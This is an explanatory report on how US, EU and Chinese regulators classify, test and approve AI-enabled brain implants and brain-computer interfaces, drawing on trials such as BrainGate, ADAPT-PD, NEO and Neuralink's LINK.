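# Regulating AI in brain implants: the precedent of high-risk implantable devices

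## Brain implants, the AI inside them and the rules they fall under

Surgeons place brain implants in or on the brain to record its electrical activity, stimulate it, or both. The most established is the deep brain stimulator, which sends electrical pulses through thin leads to structures far below the brain's surface and eases the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. A newer type, the brain-computer interface (BCI), records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, so people who cannot move or speak can operate a computer or produce sentences. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain.

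Regulators treat all of these as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates brain implants under rules that developed around pacemakers, defibrillators and deep brain stimulators, whose makers largely settled how the device would behave before they sold it. Newer implants depend heavily on machine learning, which the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* describes as a set of techniques for training algorithms to improve at a task using data. That training can continue after the device is implanted, which makes it doubtful that the older rules fit.

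### One signal, from electrode to screen

If a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles, tries to say "water" but makes no sound, her brain still produces the activity that goes with the attempt. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, locate this activity mainly in the ventral precentral gyrus, a part of the cortex that controls movement, and in neighboring areas.

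Electrodes can record this activity from three places. Penetrating electrodes enter the cortex and can distinguish single neurons, though rigid ones may inflame and scar the tissue, which degrades the signal. A thin array laid on the brain's surface does less damage but records less detail. Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, sits in a blood vessel in the brain, and doctors insert it through the jugular vein without opening the skull. Ten people received the first version, and the longest-term user has had it for more than five years, according to the Chinese news article *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (Huxiu, 2026). Each placement carries its own hazards. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews wound and neurological complications around surgery and, for devices in veins, whether the vessel stays open.

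The raw signal is faint, so an amplifier strengthens it, filters remove noise, and a converter turns it into numbers, which then have to leave the head. A cable through the skin can carry a lot of data, but it restricts movement and leaves a permanent route for infection. A wireless implant avoids both problems, but its electrodes generate data faster than a safe radio link can send it. Chips inside the implant therefore compress the recording or extract its useful features before the data go to the outside computer.

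The decoder is the software that turns recorded neural signals into an output such as cursor movement or words. Developers train it on sessions in which the user attempts known words or movements, so that it can match patterns of activity to intentions. Mavrych and colleagues cite a participant with ALS whose implant reached 97.5% word accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary, over more than eight months. They warn that much of the evidence comes from single participants or very small groups, and they treat such figures as proof of concept.

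The brain signals that go with a given intention change over time because electrodes shift, tissue grows around them, hardware ages, and the brain itself varies from day to day. This change is called neural drift. The usual remedy is recalibration, which means refitting the decoder to new data from the same user.

In its 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, the FDA counts the equipment the user controls (a prosthetic limb, a wheelchair, a computer) as one module of the device. It calls this module the "assistive effector component" and asks the maker to describe it along with the electrodes, the processing software and any stimulator. But it is becoming harder to say where a high-risk implant ends, because this module can be a consumer product that the implant's maker had no part in designing. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics'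 brain-computer interface*, reports that trial participants with the Connexus, a speech BCI made by the Texas company Paradromics, may now connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without the FDA signing off on each model.

Some systems also send signals back to the brain. If a robotic hand has touch sensors, software can convert their readings into small pulses to the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, so that the user feels the contact. Mavrych and colleagues report that these sensations have been stable and precise in human studies and help people handle objects more accurately. Speech BCIs do not currently send signals back. Tu treats stimulation as an additional exposure, to be assessed on top of the risks of having the implant.

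### What an implant reads and what it changes

Cursor BCIs and most speech BCIs only record the brain activity that accompanies an attempt to move or speak. They put no current into the brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, makes an implant of this type. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that its software translates activity associated with intended movements into computer commands, and that it does not restore the user's own movement, sensation or natural speech. A decoding error produces a stray click or a wrong word. That can matter a great deal to someone with no other means of communicating, but the device has not acted on the person's thinking. However, users adapt to a BCI with practice, as they do to any tool, and their brain signals change in the process.

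Closed-loop stimulators act on the brain directly, varying the strength or timing of stimulation with signals recorded from the same brain. A conventional deep brain stimulator is open-loop and delivers the same pulses whatever state the patient is in. In Parkinson's disease, the signal used for closed-loop stimulation is usually the beta rhythm, an oscillation of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus that tracks how impaired the patient's movement is. The implant measures the rhythm, compares it with a threshold, and adjusts the current accordingly. Some patients with epilepsy also have closed-loop stimulators. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists trials in depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, chronic pain and stroke rehabilitation.

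A closed-loop stimulator for depression is meant to change how a person feels, so it clearly acts on mental life. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has a motor purpose, but Mavrych and colleagues note that stimulating the usual targets also improves some non-motor features. In a closed-loop device, the current adjusts automatically, so it can rise or fall without the patient doing anything or noticing.

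In a further group of implants, AI shapes the output. A generative model, the sort of AI that composes text, works on the decoded signal before anyone else sees the result. The user might spell out "I would like" and choose from several suggested endings, or select a rough reply that the model expands into a paragraph. Synchron has used OpenAI's models to extend what its users can do, according to Huxiu. Electrically, such an implant only reads from the brain, but it also affects what the person expresses, because some of the words come from the model. It may affect thought as well, if someone who communicates slowly and with effort accepts a ready-made sentence that is close to the intended one but not the same.

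Decoding a sentence is hard to separate from helping to write it. An earlier speech BCI that Mavrych and colleagues describe got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. The system was more accurate with fewer words to choose from, so part of its accuracy came from assumptions about what the user could be saying. Sentence completion relies on such assumptions much more. In a paper on medical devices in general, the FDA uses the term "GenAI-enabled device" for one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". A speech implant sold with sentence completion built in clearly fits that definition. It is less clear whether a chatbot that the user happens to run on a phone connected to the implant does. That probably depends on the intended use, meaning the purpose the maker claims for the product.

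One implant can also belong to more than one of these groups. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient who had an implant, made by the German company CorTec, to aid the recovery of movement through stimulation. The patient also used it to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of a single implant doing both with identical hardware. If the same hardware can do both, a regulator cannot tell what an implant does from its hardware alone.

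### Locked, self-adjusting and learning devices

Whether an implant reads or stimulates is separate from whether its behaviour stays fixed. That behaviour may vary in two quite different ways, which people often confuse.

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. A phone app that identifies plants from photographs usually works this way. A self-adjusting device varies its output with the patient's signals but follows a fixed rule, much as a thermostat turns the heating up and down with the temperature of a room. A learning device changes its rule during use, because its model is retrained on new data. For example, a phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary and starts to suggest different words for the same few letters.

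A closed-loop stimulator with fixed thresholds is self-adjusting, whereas a BCI whose decoder is refitted to its user's recent signals is a learning device, even if each refit is small and meant to maintain performance. Because of neural drift, a locked decoder can get worse over time, and a decoder that works equally well for years may have done so only by changing. Keeping a BCI's software constant can therefore conflict with keeping its performance constant.

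The word "adaptive" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Neurologists call closed-loop stimulation for Parkinson's disease "adaptive" deep brain stimulation. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning, in which the same inputs may produce different outputs before and after the model changes. A closed-loop stimulator with fixed thresholds is adaptive only in the neurologists' sense.

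Regulators have far more experience with locked models. In a 2019 discussion paper on AI software, the FDA noted that the products it had cleared or approved until then were typically locked, and that changes beyond the original authorization would probably need a new review. Some years later, with about 950 AI devices authorized, Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* reported that the agency had yet to approve one that could update itself over time. However, Lampert and colleagues describe a growing emphasis in BCI research on algorithms that calibrate themselves, because signals differ between users and change within each user.

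### From classification to recall

China's counterpart to the FDA is the National Medical Products Administration, and the United Kingdom's is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The European Union has no single equivalent. Its member states designate private organizations, called notified bodies, to assess higher-risk devices before they are sold.

Implants go through broadly similar regulatory stages everywhere, and this outline follows the American ones. The FDA first classifies devices by risk. Its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* gives ventricular needles as an example of Class I, aneurysm clips of Class II, and deep brain stimulators of Class III, the highest-risk class. To try an unapproved high-risk implant in people, the maker needs an investigational device exemption (IDE), which the FDA generally grants if the potential benefits justify the risks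 and the study keeps those risks as low as it reasonably can. To sell a Class III implant, the maker normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence of reasonable safety and effectiveness. Many lower-risk devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. To make a significant change to an approved implant, the maker applies for a PMA supplement. Once the device is on sale, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, and the FDA can require further studies. If something goes wrong, the device may be recalled, but a recall can mean correcting the device instead of removing it, so a recalled implant may stay in the body.

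As of December 2026, deep brain stimulators are in routine use, as are closed-loop stimulators for epilepsy and, from Medtronic, for Parkinson's disease. BCIs have barely reached the market. China's regulator approved Neuracle's NEO system in March 2026, and Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes it as the first invasive BCI in the world to be approved. In the United States, Precision Neuroscience has clearance for a surface array that may stay in place for up to 30 days, while BCIs meant to stay for years remain in trials. Neuralink, with more than 30 participants so far, received permission in November for a pivotal trial, the kind meant to support an application for approval. Paradromics is running an earlier-stage feasibility study, which has been open to eligible people across the country since October. Synchron paused enrolment for its second-generation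 Stentrode in November because of the performance of a lead, the wire between the electrodes and the implanted electronics. Huxiu reports that the company had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked for the pause.

These trials are long by software standards. University of Michigan Health says that a participant who received the Paradromics implant there will be followed for six years, and a decoder may need recalibrating repeatedly in that time. In its 2021 guidance, the FDA anticipated some of this by asking makers to include hazards from algorithm updates in their risk analysis, and to verify and validate software again after changing it. But the guidance is not binding, the agency presents it as initial thinking, and it does not cover implants for depression and other psychiatric conditions. The agency's wider frameworks are older, and *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and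 Loud, 2025) describes them as built for static devices. An approval rests on evidence about a product as it stood at one moment, which leaves open how the rules apply to a product that keeps changing.

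## How regulators decide which implants are high-risk

An implant's risk class largely determines what its maker must prove before selling it. In the United States, the FDA assigns the class by considering, in turn, whether the product is a device, what its maker intends it for, whether something comparable is already on the market, and how much the agency knows about controlling its risks.

### The American sorting rule

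Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, an implant can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or "to affect the structure or any function of the body", even with no disease involved. Either way, it must not work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolized, a requirement that separates devices from drugs. According to the court opinion in *Nutrilab v. Schweiker*, Congress added the matching clause about bodily structure and function to the definition of drugs in 1938 because some products fell outside the "disease" wording.

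Both definitions depend on intent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines this as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The FDA can infer it from their claims, the product's design or how they sell it, so a use can count as intended even if the packaging doesn't mention it. But if neurologists begin using a stimulator approved for Parkinson's disease to treat depression, the maker's knowledge of the practice does not by itself make depression an intended use.

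The three classes of medical device are usually described as low, moderate and high risk, and a device's class also depends partly on how much the FDA knows about it. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device belongs in Class I if general controls, the basic duties that apply to every device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. It belongs in Class II if general controls are not enough but the FDA has enough information to write special controls for it, such as performance standards or patient registries. It belongs in Class III if the agency lacks the information to rely on either kind of control and the device also supports life, matters substantially to preventing impaired health, or presents "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". A device can therefore move down a class as evidence about it builds up.

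A type of device that nobody sold before May 28, 1976 starts in Class III automatically, whatever its risk. Makers usually get a device out of Class III through 510(k) clearance, by showing that it has the same intended use as a lower-class device already on the market, called the predicate, and that any technical differences do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If no predicate exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the new type based on its risks. The agency can decline if it does not consider the device low to moderate risk. If the request succeeds, the device becomes a predicate itself, so competitors of the first new kind of implant to succeed could then use the 510(k) route.

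Devices that stay in Class III normally need PMA, which requires more evidence. Devices for conditions affecting no more than 8,000 US patients can instead qualify for a humanitarian exemption. The application resembles one for PMA, but the maker does not have to prove effectiveness. The FDA notes that a deep brain stimulator has reached patients this way.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implants and life-supporting or life-sustaining devices* requires the FDA to put an implant in Class III, the highest-risk class, unless it finds that unnecessary, in which case it must publish its reasons. Unless the FDA decides otherwise to protect health, the definition of "implant" reproduced by Lexaris covers only devices meant to stay in the body continuously for 30 days or more, so an electrode meant to stay in the skull for four weeks may not count.

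### A permanent speech implant

A speech BCI that a person with ALS will keep for years is a device under either definition. No permanent speech BCI is on the US market to serve as a predicate, and a De Novo request would have to present brain surgery and a lasting implant as low to moderate risk. That leaves Class III and PMA. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attribute the Class III status of BCIs to their life-supporting nature, but that reason fits a pacemaker better, because losing a voice when a speech BCI fails is grave but not usually fatal. The surgical risk, the shortage of information and the presumption about implants are stronger reasons for Class III.

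The EU reaches the same result more directly. Numbered rules in Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) assign each device to Class I, IIa, IIb or III. Rule 8 puts long-term implants in Class IIb, except for certain kinds that it puts in Class III. A speech BCI with electrodes on or in the cortex qualifies for Class III on two grounds, because it touches the central nervous system and because it is "active", meaning that it runs on a power source other than the body or gravity.

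China had no dedicated rule until June 30, 2026, when its regulator released two sets of principles, one for classifying BCI medical devices and one for naming them (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*). Every implantable BCI goes into Class III, regardless of how deep its electrodes go. For example, Neuracle's NEO is in Class III even though its electrodes rest outside the brain's tough outer membrane (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*).

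Under China's naming rules, the name of a brain-computer interface device includes its function. Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example "Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Hand Motor Function Compensation System". A doctor can tell from such a name where the device goes and what it is for, but not whether its decoder is locked or keeps learning.

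The three systems differ more over the software around the implant. In the US, the FDA classifies an accessory by its own risks, regardless of the class of the device it works with. Sentence-completion software sold as a separate accessory to a speech BCI could therefore be in a lower class than the implant. In the EU, Rule 8 explicitly includes accessories to active implants, so the same software would be Class III. China's regulator evaluates the complete system and generally does not classify BCIs as standalone medical software.

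Under China's rules, the use of AI can also raise a device's class. China Briefing (2026) reports that a non-invasive BCI for retraining movement after a stroke can be Class II without AI, but becomes Class III if AI decodes the patient's intentions, because a misreading could cause physical injury. An implant is already in the top class, so adding AI does not change its classification. American experience with AI is mostly with lower-risk devices. In *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) counts roughly 1,450 authorized devices, most of them cleared through 510(k) as moderate risk.

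### Precision's electrode array

In March 2025 the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7-T, a thin film of electrodes that surgeons slide onto the surface of the brain, as a Class II (moderate-risk) device. The existing federal regulation on cortical electrodes covers those placed temporarily on the brain's surface to record or stimulate, and Precision requested clearance for use lasting less than 30 days.

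The clearance documents from the FDA (2025) show that a device can differ considerably from its predicate in technical design and still count as substantially equivalent. The predicate was a family of electrode strips and grids from Ad-Tech, a medical instrument company, with at most 128 contacts spaced 10 millimeters apart. Precision's array has 1,024 contacts spaced 0.4 millimeters apart, uses a different film material and permits a higher charge density at each contact. To support its case for equivalence, the company submitted bench tests and a study in 16 pigs that compared its array with Ad-Tech's. Its summary does not rely on a clinical trial. Much of the case rested on the unchanged intended use, since both products record, monitor and stimulate the brain's surface for a short time, with stimulation only for mapping the brain.

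In Citeline's *Precision Neuroscience’s FDA Clearance For Core Component Of Brain Implant*, Precision's chief science officer described the FDA's decision on its array as the first full clearance for "a company developing a next-generation wireless BCI". The wording is careful because the wireless BCI is still in development. The cleared array has no wireless capability, contains no software and draws its power from a separate recording system. The FDA has not cleared a decoder. The clearance lets Precision sell the array for clinical uses such as brain mapping, and could give it recordings lasting weeks instead of hours, which it expects will help it build the full system.

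The array's clearance is therefore weak evidence that BCIs can get to market through 510(k). A permanent version with a decoder would have a different intended use and would trigger the presumption that implants belong in Class III. The array does show how much US classification depends on whether a device is meant to stay in the body for 30 days. The array was cleared as Class II in the United States, but it would be Class III in the EU, where Rule 7 assigns that class to surgical devices meant for short-term direct contact with the central nervous system.

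### Reading and stimulating

An implant's class seems to depend more on where the electrodes go and how long they stay than on whether the device stimulates the brain or only records from it. A permanent implant that stimulates generally faces no stricter class than one that only records. A recording implant already meets the conditions for Class III in the EU, and in the United States it faces the same presumption as a stimulator. Stimulation also does not automatically put a device in the top class, since the FDA gives neurostimulators as an example of Class II, although deep brain stimulators are in Class III.

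In the EU, a brain implant is in Class III even if it only monitors physiological processes, because Rule 8 of Annex VIII covers active implants whether or not they stimulate, and the strictest rule applies when several fit. Schroder and colleagues write that a medical BCI drops to Class II if it only monitors, which can be true of a headset but not of an implant. Closed-loop stimulators can also fall into Class III under Rule 22, which covers active therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnostic function significantly determines how the device manages the patient.

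In China, a product counts as a BCI only if it decodes signals from the central nervous system in real time and supports real-time interaction between the patient and an external device. An implant that controls a cursor can qualify without sending current into the brain, because the user acts through the device and responds to what it does. Chen and colleagues also count an approved closed-loop deep brain stimulator among China's BCI-related products. Conventional stimulators that only send pulses and implants that only collect data do not qualify.

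Cisema's reading that these one-way products fall outside the BCI guidance is more plausible than China Briefing's claim that they fall outside medical device regulation entirely. That claim goes too far because the Chinese definition of a medical device, set out in Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026), includes products for treating disease, and a conventional stimulator for Parkinson's disease is plainly one.

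### Implants for healthy people

Suppose a company sells healthy adults an implant that it promises will improve their memory. In the United States, the clause on bodily functions covers the implant even though the buyers have no disease. Leaving the word "memory" out of advertisements might not change that, because the FDA can use a product's design as evidence that it is meant to affect the body, as Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) explains.

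Calling the implant a wellness product would not exempt it from device rules either. The FDA generally chooses not to enforce those rules against low-risk wellness hardware, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that such products must be non-invasive and not implanted. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) says the statute itself excludes software from device regulation if it is meant solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A separate coaching app that used the implant's data might therefore be exempt, but the implant and the software that runs it would not be.

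The memory implant would start in Class III, and its maker would then have the harder task of justifying its risks. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must weigh "any probable benefit to health" against the probable risk of injury or illness. A sharper memory in a healthy person is not obviously a benefit to health, and the risks of brain surgery are real. The law does not ban enhancement implants, but they offer little that clearly counts as a benefit under it. Off-label use could be an easier route. If a doctor gave a healthy person an implant approved for patients, the maker's knowledge of this alone would not create a new intended use, provided the maker did not promote that use.

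The status of a read-only implant is less certain. If a healthy person buys one to send messages hands-free, the FDA could argue that it affects a bodily function by giving the brain a new way to act. The maker could reply that the implant only records activity that would have occurred anyway. The FDA probably has the better argument, especially for electrodes that penetrate the cortex, but the legal wording is ambiguous.

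European law has a clearer gap for brain implants without a medical purpose. The European Union regulation normally requires a medical purpose, but its Annex XVI lists six groups of products that it covers without one. One group is brain-stimulation equipment that applies "electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the cranium". This wording fits a headset well, but whether it covers a stimulating implant is open to argument, because the implant's current starts inside the skull. It cannot cover an implant that only reads brain signals. Another group covers products inserted by surgery, but only if they are meant to modify anatomy or fix body parts in place.

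A regulator might still argue that an implant that stimulates the brain for enhancement is a medical device, because the regulation's definition includes modifying a "physiological process". But the definition lists this among "specific medical purposes", which weakens the argument. If the argument failed, the implant would be regulated under general product safety law instead. That would be strange, because the European Commission put non-medical brain-stimulation equipment in Class III in 2022, so a magnetic headset for concentration could face stricter rules than an implant in the cortex.

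The EU has a suitable test for products on the list. Because these products have no medical benefit to weigh, the maker must show that the product presents no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable for its use. China's BCI device rules do not cover enhancement. Makers of non-medical products there must state that the products are not for medical purposes and must not claim medical effects. Neither Cisema nor China Briefing mentions an exception for products that require surgery.

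### Bodily risk and influence on thought

Under these rules, a product's class does not depend on how far it can influence what someone thinks or says. For example, one permanent speech implant might type the letters its user spells, while another with the same electrodes offers whole sentences to accept. The second has far more influence over what the user says, but it needs no extra surgery and delivers no current, so both are Class III for the same reasons.

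Defenders of the existing law can answer that "any function of the body" already includes functions of the brain, such as remembering and speaking. This seems right about the FDA's authority, so Congress does not need to pass a new statute before the agency can regulate an implant meant to change mood or memory. The argument also partly holds for risk, because "illness" need not mean physical illness. If stimulation causes mania, the FDA can count that as it counts other harms.

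Risk classification gives little weight to influence that does not make the user ill. A user may come to accept the software's phrasing out of fatigue, or sound more agreeable than they feel. These effects are hard to describe as injury or illness, and because they may be unintended, the clause on bodily functions does not cover them. Giving them little weight does not change the class of a permanent implant, which is already the highest. It matters more for a sentence-completion accessory that the FDA classifies separately, where influence on the user may be the main risk.

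## What evidence an implant needs before it is sold

To sell a Class III implant through premarket approval, the maker has to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, there is reasonable assurance of safety if the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness if the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

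The FDA weighs an implant's risks against its benefits when judging safety, so it may accept a risk in an implant that lets a paralyzed person communicate but refuse the same risk in one that treats a mild tremor. Neither the definition of safety nor the definition of effectiveness requires the device to outperform existing treatments. The regulation requires "valid scientific evidence", which includes well-controlled trials but also studies without matched controls and well-documented case histories by qualified experts. A small study with no comparison group can therefore legally support an approval if the FDA finds it convincing.

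### From bench tests to premarket approval

The first tests of an implant do not involve patients. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces has separate headings for bench tests of the electrodes, the leads and connectors, the implanted casing, the stimulation output and the radio link, followed by tests of the whole system. It also covers sterility, the body's reaction to the materials, electromagnetic interference and MRI safety.

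Animal studies then examine the device's effects on living tissue, which electrical measurements can miss. Tu describes sheep studies of Synchron's blood-vessel implant in which new tissue grew over the device and the vessel wall changed unevenly. But the electrodes' impedance, a standard check on their condition, stayed stable. A regulator can learn from such studies how harm might arise, but not how often it will happen in people.

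To begin testing an implant in people, the maker applies to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE), and the agency has 30 days to respond. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on people, must also approve the study. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the board checks the consent process, weighs the risks against the benefits and reviews the study at least once a year. The board can approve a study that offers participants no direct benefit if the study is likely to produce useful knowledge.

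The first human trial is often an early feasibility study, which tests whether the idea works and collects initial safety data. The FDA recommends one for a BCI still in development when bench and animal tests cannot provide the information needed to finish it. A pivotal trial comes later and tests a more settled design against outcomes chosen in advance.

In the PMA application, the maker submits the trial results along with the laboratory data and details of how it manufactures the device. The FDA can consult a panel of outside experts and inspect the factory. The review nominally takes 180 days, but requests for more information can extend it considerably.

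Wilkins and colleagues say implanted BCIs are likely to need both the IDE and PMA stages, partly because they may change a patient's personality over the long term. However, the trials described below mostly measured physical harm and movement.

### The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs

The guidance covers implants that restore lost movement or sensation in people with paralysis or amputation, including implants connected to nerves outside the brain. A speech BCI for someone with ALS seems to qualify, since speaking is a movement and the guidance lists communication devices among the things a BCI may control. An implant for aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke, fits less clearly because the person may still be able to move their mouth normally. If the guidance does not describe an implant's use or technology, the FDA asks the maker to consult the agency before applying.

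Much of the guidance concerns hardware, sometimes in great detail. For leads alone, makers should describe the number, length, diameter, insulation, conductor material, impedance and method of fixation, among other things. This partly reflects what the agency learned from older implants, in which leads are a known point of failure.

The FDA wants a description of every algorithm in the implant's software, preferably with flow charts showing where its inputs come from and what its outputs control. The maker should also describe any separate configuration for calibration and every alert the user might receive. A flow chart works well for a stimulator that raises the current when a signal crosses a threshold. For a decoder based on a neural network, it can show that recordings go in and words come out, but not why a particular recording produced "water" instead of "walker", so the maker has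 to rely more on test results as evidence.

The FDA's broader 2023 guidance on device software sets two levels of documentation. In a note added to its BCI guidance, the FDA says that implanted BCIs should generally meet the higher level, called Enhanced. At this level the maker supplies the detailed software design and the results of tests on individual parts of the program and on the finished system.

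The guidance also covers human factors, meaning whether people can use the device safely in practice. Wilkins and colleagues note that it discusses patient selection, study design and endpoints as well. It leaves the maker to propose much of the detail, which is reasonable for a technology with so many possible uses. But this also means two companies making similar implants can submit results that are hard to compare.

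### Fourteen people in the BrainGate study

The longest-running trial of an implanted BCI is run by BrainGate, an American research consortium that began implanting people in 2004. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers all 14 people who had received its device by the end of 2021. They had weakness or paralysis in all four limbs from spinal cord injury, ALS or a brainstem stroke. Surgeons placed one or two small 96-electrode arrays in the motor cortex and wired them to a socket screwed to the skull that came out through the scalp.

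The participants had the device for a total of 12,203 days, an average of 872 days each. The researchers recorded 342 adverse events and judged 68 to be related to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the socket or the incision, often caused by a caregiver cleaning the area too vigorously. Nobody developed a device-related infection inside the skull, and no device-related event led to a death, a permanent increase in disability or the removal of an implant.

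These results are encouraging, but they cannot rule out a fairly common serious harm. The main safety test was whether the device caused an event in the first year that led to its removal, to death or to permanently increased disability. None of the 12 people who took part for more than a year had such an event in that first year. If the true risk were one in ten, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no events among 12 people. The large number of implant days does not remove this uncertainty, because a hazard that depends on a person's anatomy or medical history may show up only when more people receive the device.

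The study was also open-label and nonrandomized, meaning everyone knew who had the implant and there was no comparison group. The researchers therefore had to decide case by case which problems the device had caused. This is easy for sore skin next to the socket, but it was much harder for a man who had prolonged, unexplained seizures more than 18 months after surgery. The seizures began in the temporal lobe, some distance from the array, and he later returned to the study. Some people with severe brain injuries have seizures without an implant, so it is impossible to tell from one case whether the device contributed. Rubin and colleagues rate their evidence as Class IV, the lowest grade on the scale that neurologists use.

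The BrainGate study is good evidence that people can live with electrodes in the cortex for years, but weaker evidence about any particular company's product. A newer, fully implanted device has no socket in the scalp, so it should avoid the most common problem in the study. But it may have a battery and sealed electronics inside the body, which BrainGate's device did not. The surgery and electrode materials can also differ.

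This evidence is even less useful for judging software. BrainGate's hardware hardly changed after 2004, while its researchers developed new ways to decode the signals. Two early participants also had abrupt changes in recording quality or no usable signals from the start, which the researchers reported separately from adverse events. Tu argues that losing a function can be a safety problem when the person depends on it and has no effective fallback, which means a device can be unsafe even if it causes no physical injury.

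### The trials behind two approved devices

Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, which the FDA approved in February 2025, had an easier starting point because ordinary deep brain stimulation was already an accepted treatment for Parkinson's disease. Its trial, ADAPT-PD, reported on 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation and compared their results after they switched to adaptive (closed-loop) stimulation. The main measure was how many hours a day their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements.

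Most participants did about as well by this measure as they had before. This is evidence that switching is reasonable for similar patients, but it does not show that adaptive stimulation is better. Participants also knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own good hours, so their expectations could have affected their answers. Because the trial selected people who had already responded well to stimulation, its results may not apply to those who respond poorly.

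Even so, ADAPT-PD has an advantage that most BCI studies lack, because each participant had already used a good treatment that the new one could be compared with. The stimulator also follows a fixed rule once a doctor has set it up, so it behaves for patients much as it did in the trial.

Neuracle's NEO had no such predecessor when China approved it in March 2026. The approval was based on a trial in a few dozen people paralyzed by spinal cord injuries in the neck. The implant detects when a person tries to move a hand, and a decoder uses that signal to operate an air-powered glove that closes the person's fingers around an object.

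The narrow purpose makes the evidence easier to judge. An assessor can watch whether someone picks up a cup, then turn the system off and ask them to try again. This comparison within one person is persuasive evidence of the glove's immediate effect, even without a separate control group. It is weaker evidence of recovery that continues with the glove off, because months of practice could also improve the hand. A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare surgical complications, though NEO's electrodes do not enter the brain tissue, which should reduce some of the risks.

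NEO's approval shows that a regulator will accept a BCI trial far smaller than is usual for a new drug. The same amount of evidence may not be enough for a speech implant. Its output is more varied than a hand's grip, and its errors are harder to define than a dropped cup, because a decoded sentence can be fluent and still not be what the person meant.

### Neuralink's LINK trial

Neuralink announced on November 25, 2026 that the FDA had authorized LINK, which the company called the "first pivotal trial for an implantable brain-computer interface in the US" in a statement quoted by Silverman. The company said that people with ALS might be eligible. Recruitment is open, according to Neuralink's *Apply* page.

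*Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the LINK trial will test Neuralink's N1 implant in adults with severe paralysis from ALS. Participants will try to move a cursor, type and operate assistive technology, and the trial will emphasize results that make them more independent in daily life. Neuralink expects to use several US sites. Its earlier feasibility studies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have already included more than twice as many people as BrainGate's published safety record.

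Neuralink announced the trial without saying how many people it would enroll, how long it would run or which hospitals would take part, details an outsider would need to judge it. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives a follow-up period of 24 months after implantation. If this is right, even someone who received the implant in December 2026 would not finish follow-up until December 2028, although Neuralink might be able to apply for approval using earlier results.

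Neither Silverman nor Faisal reports what result would count as success, whether there is a comparison group, or whether the decoder may change during the study. These details matter more than the number of hospitals. A target of "participants can control a cursor" would be easy to meet, since people have done this with implants for about two decades. A target based on how much participants use the device at home, unaided, would be much harder to meet.

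Neuralink's first feasibility study, PRIME, is still running, and Faisal reports that its registry entry now gives September 2027 as the expected date for completing its main measurements. The pivotal trial, LINK, has therefore started before PRIME has finished. The FDA can allow this if it judges the results so far good enough to proceed, but LINK's first participants will have to decide about surgery without PRIME's full results.

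### Small studies and unsettled outcomes

BCI research can look larger than it is. Tu cites a review of trials from 1998 to 2023 that found 165 scientific papers but only 67 people with implants. One person may appear in several papers, each about a different ability, so many successful results can come from very few people. The published 12-month results of Synchron's SWITCH trial covered four people. None had a blocked vessel, and the eight adverse effects attributed to the device were mild, which is about as much as a trial of four people can show.

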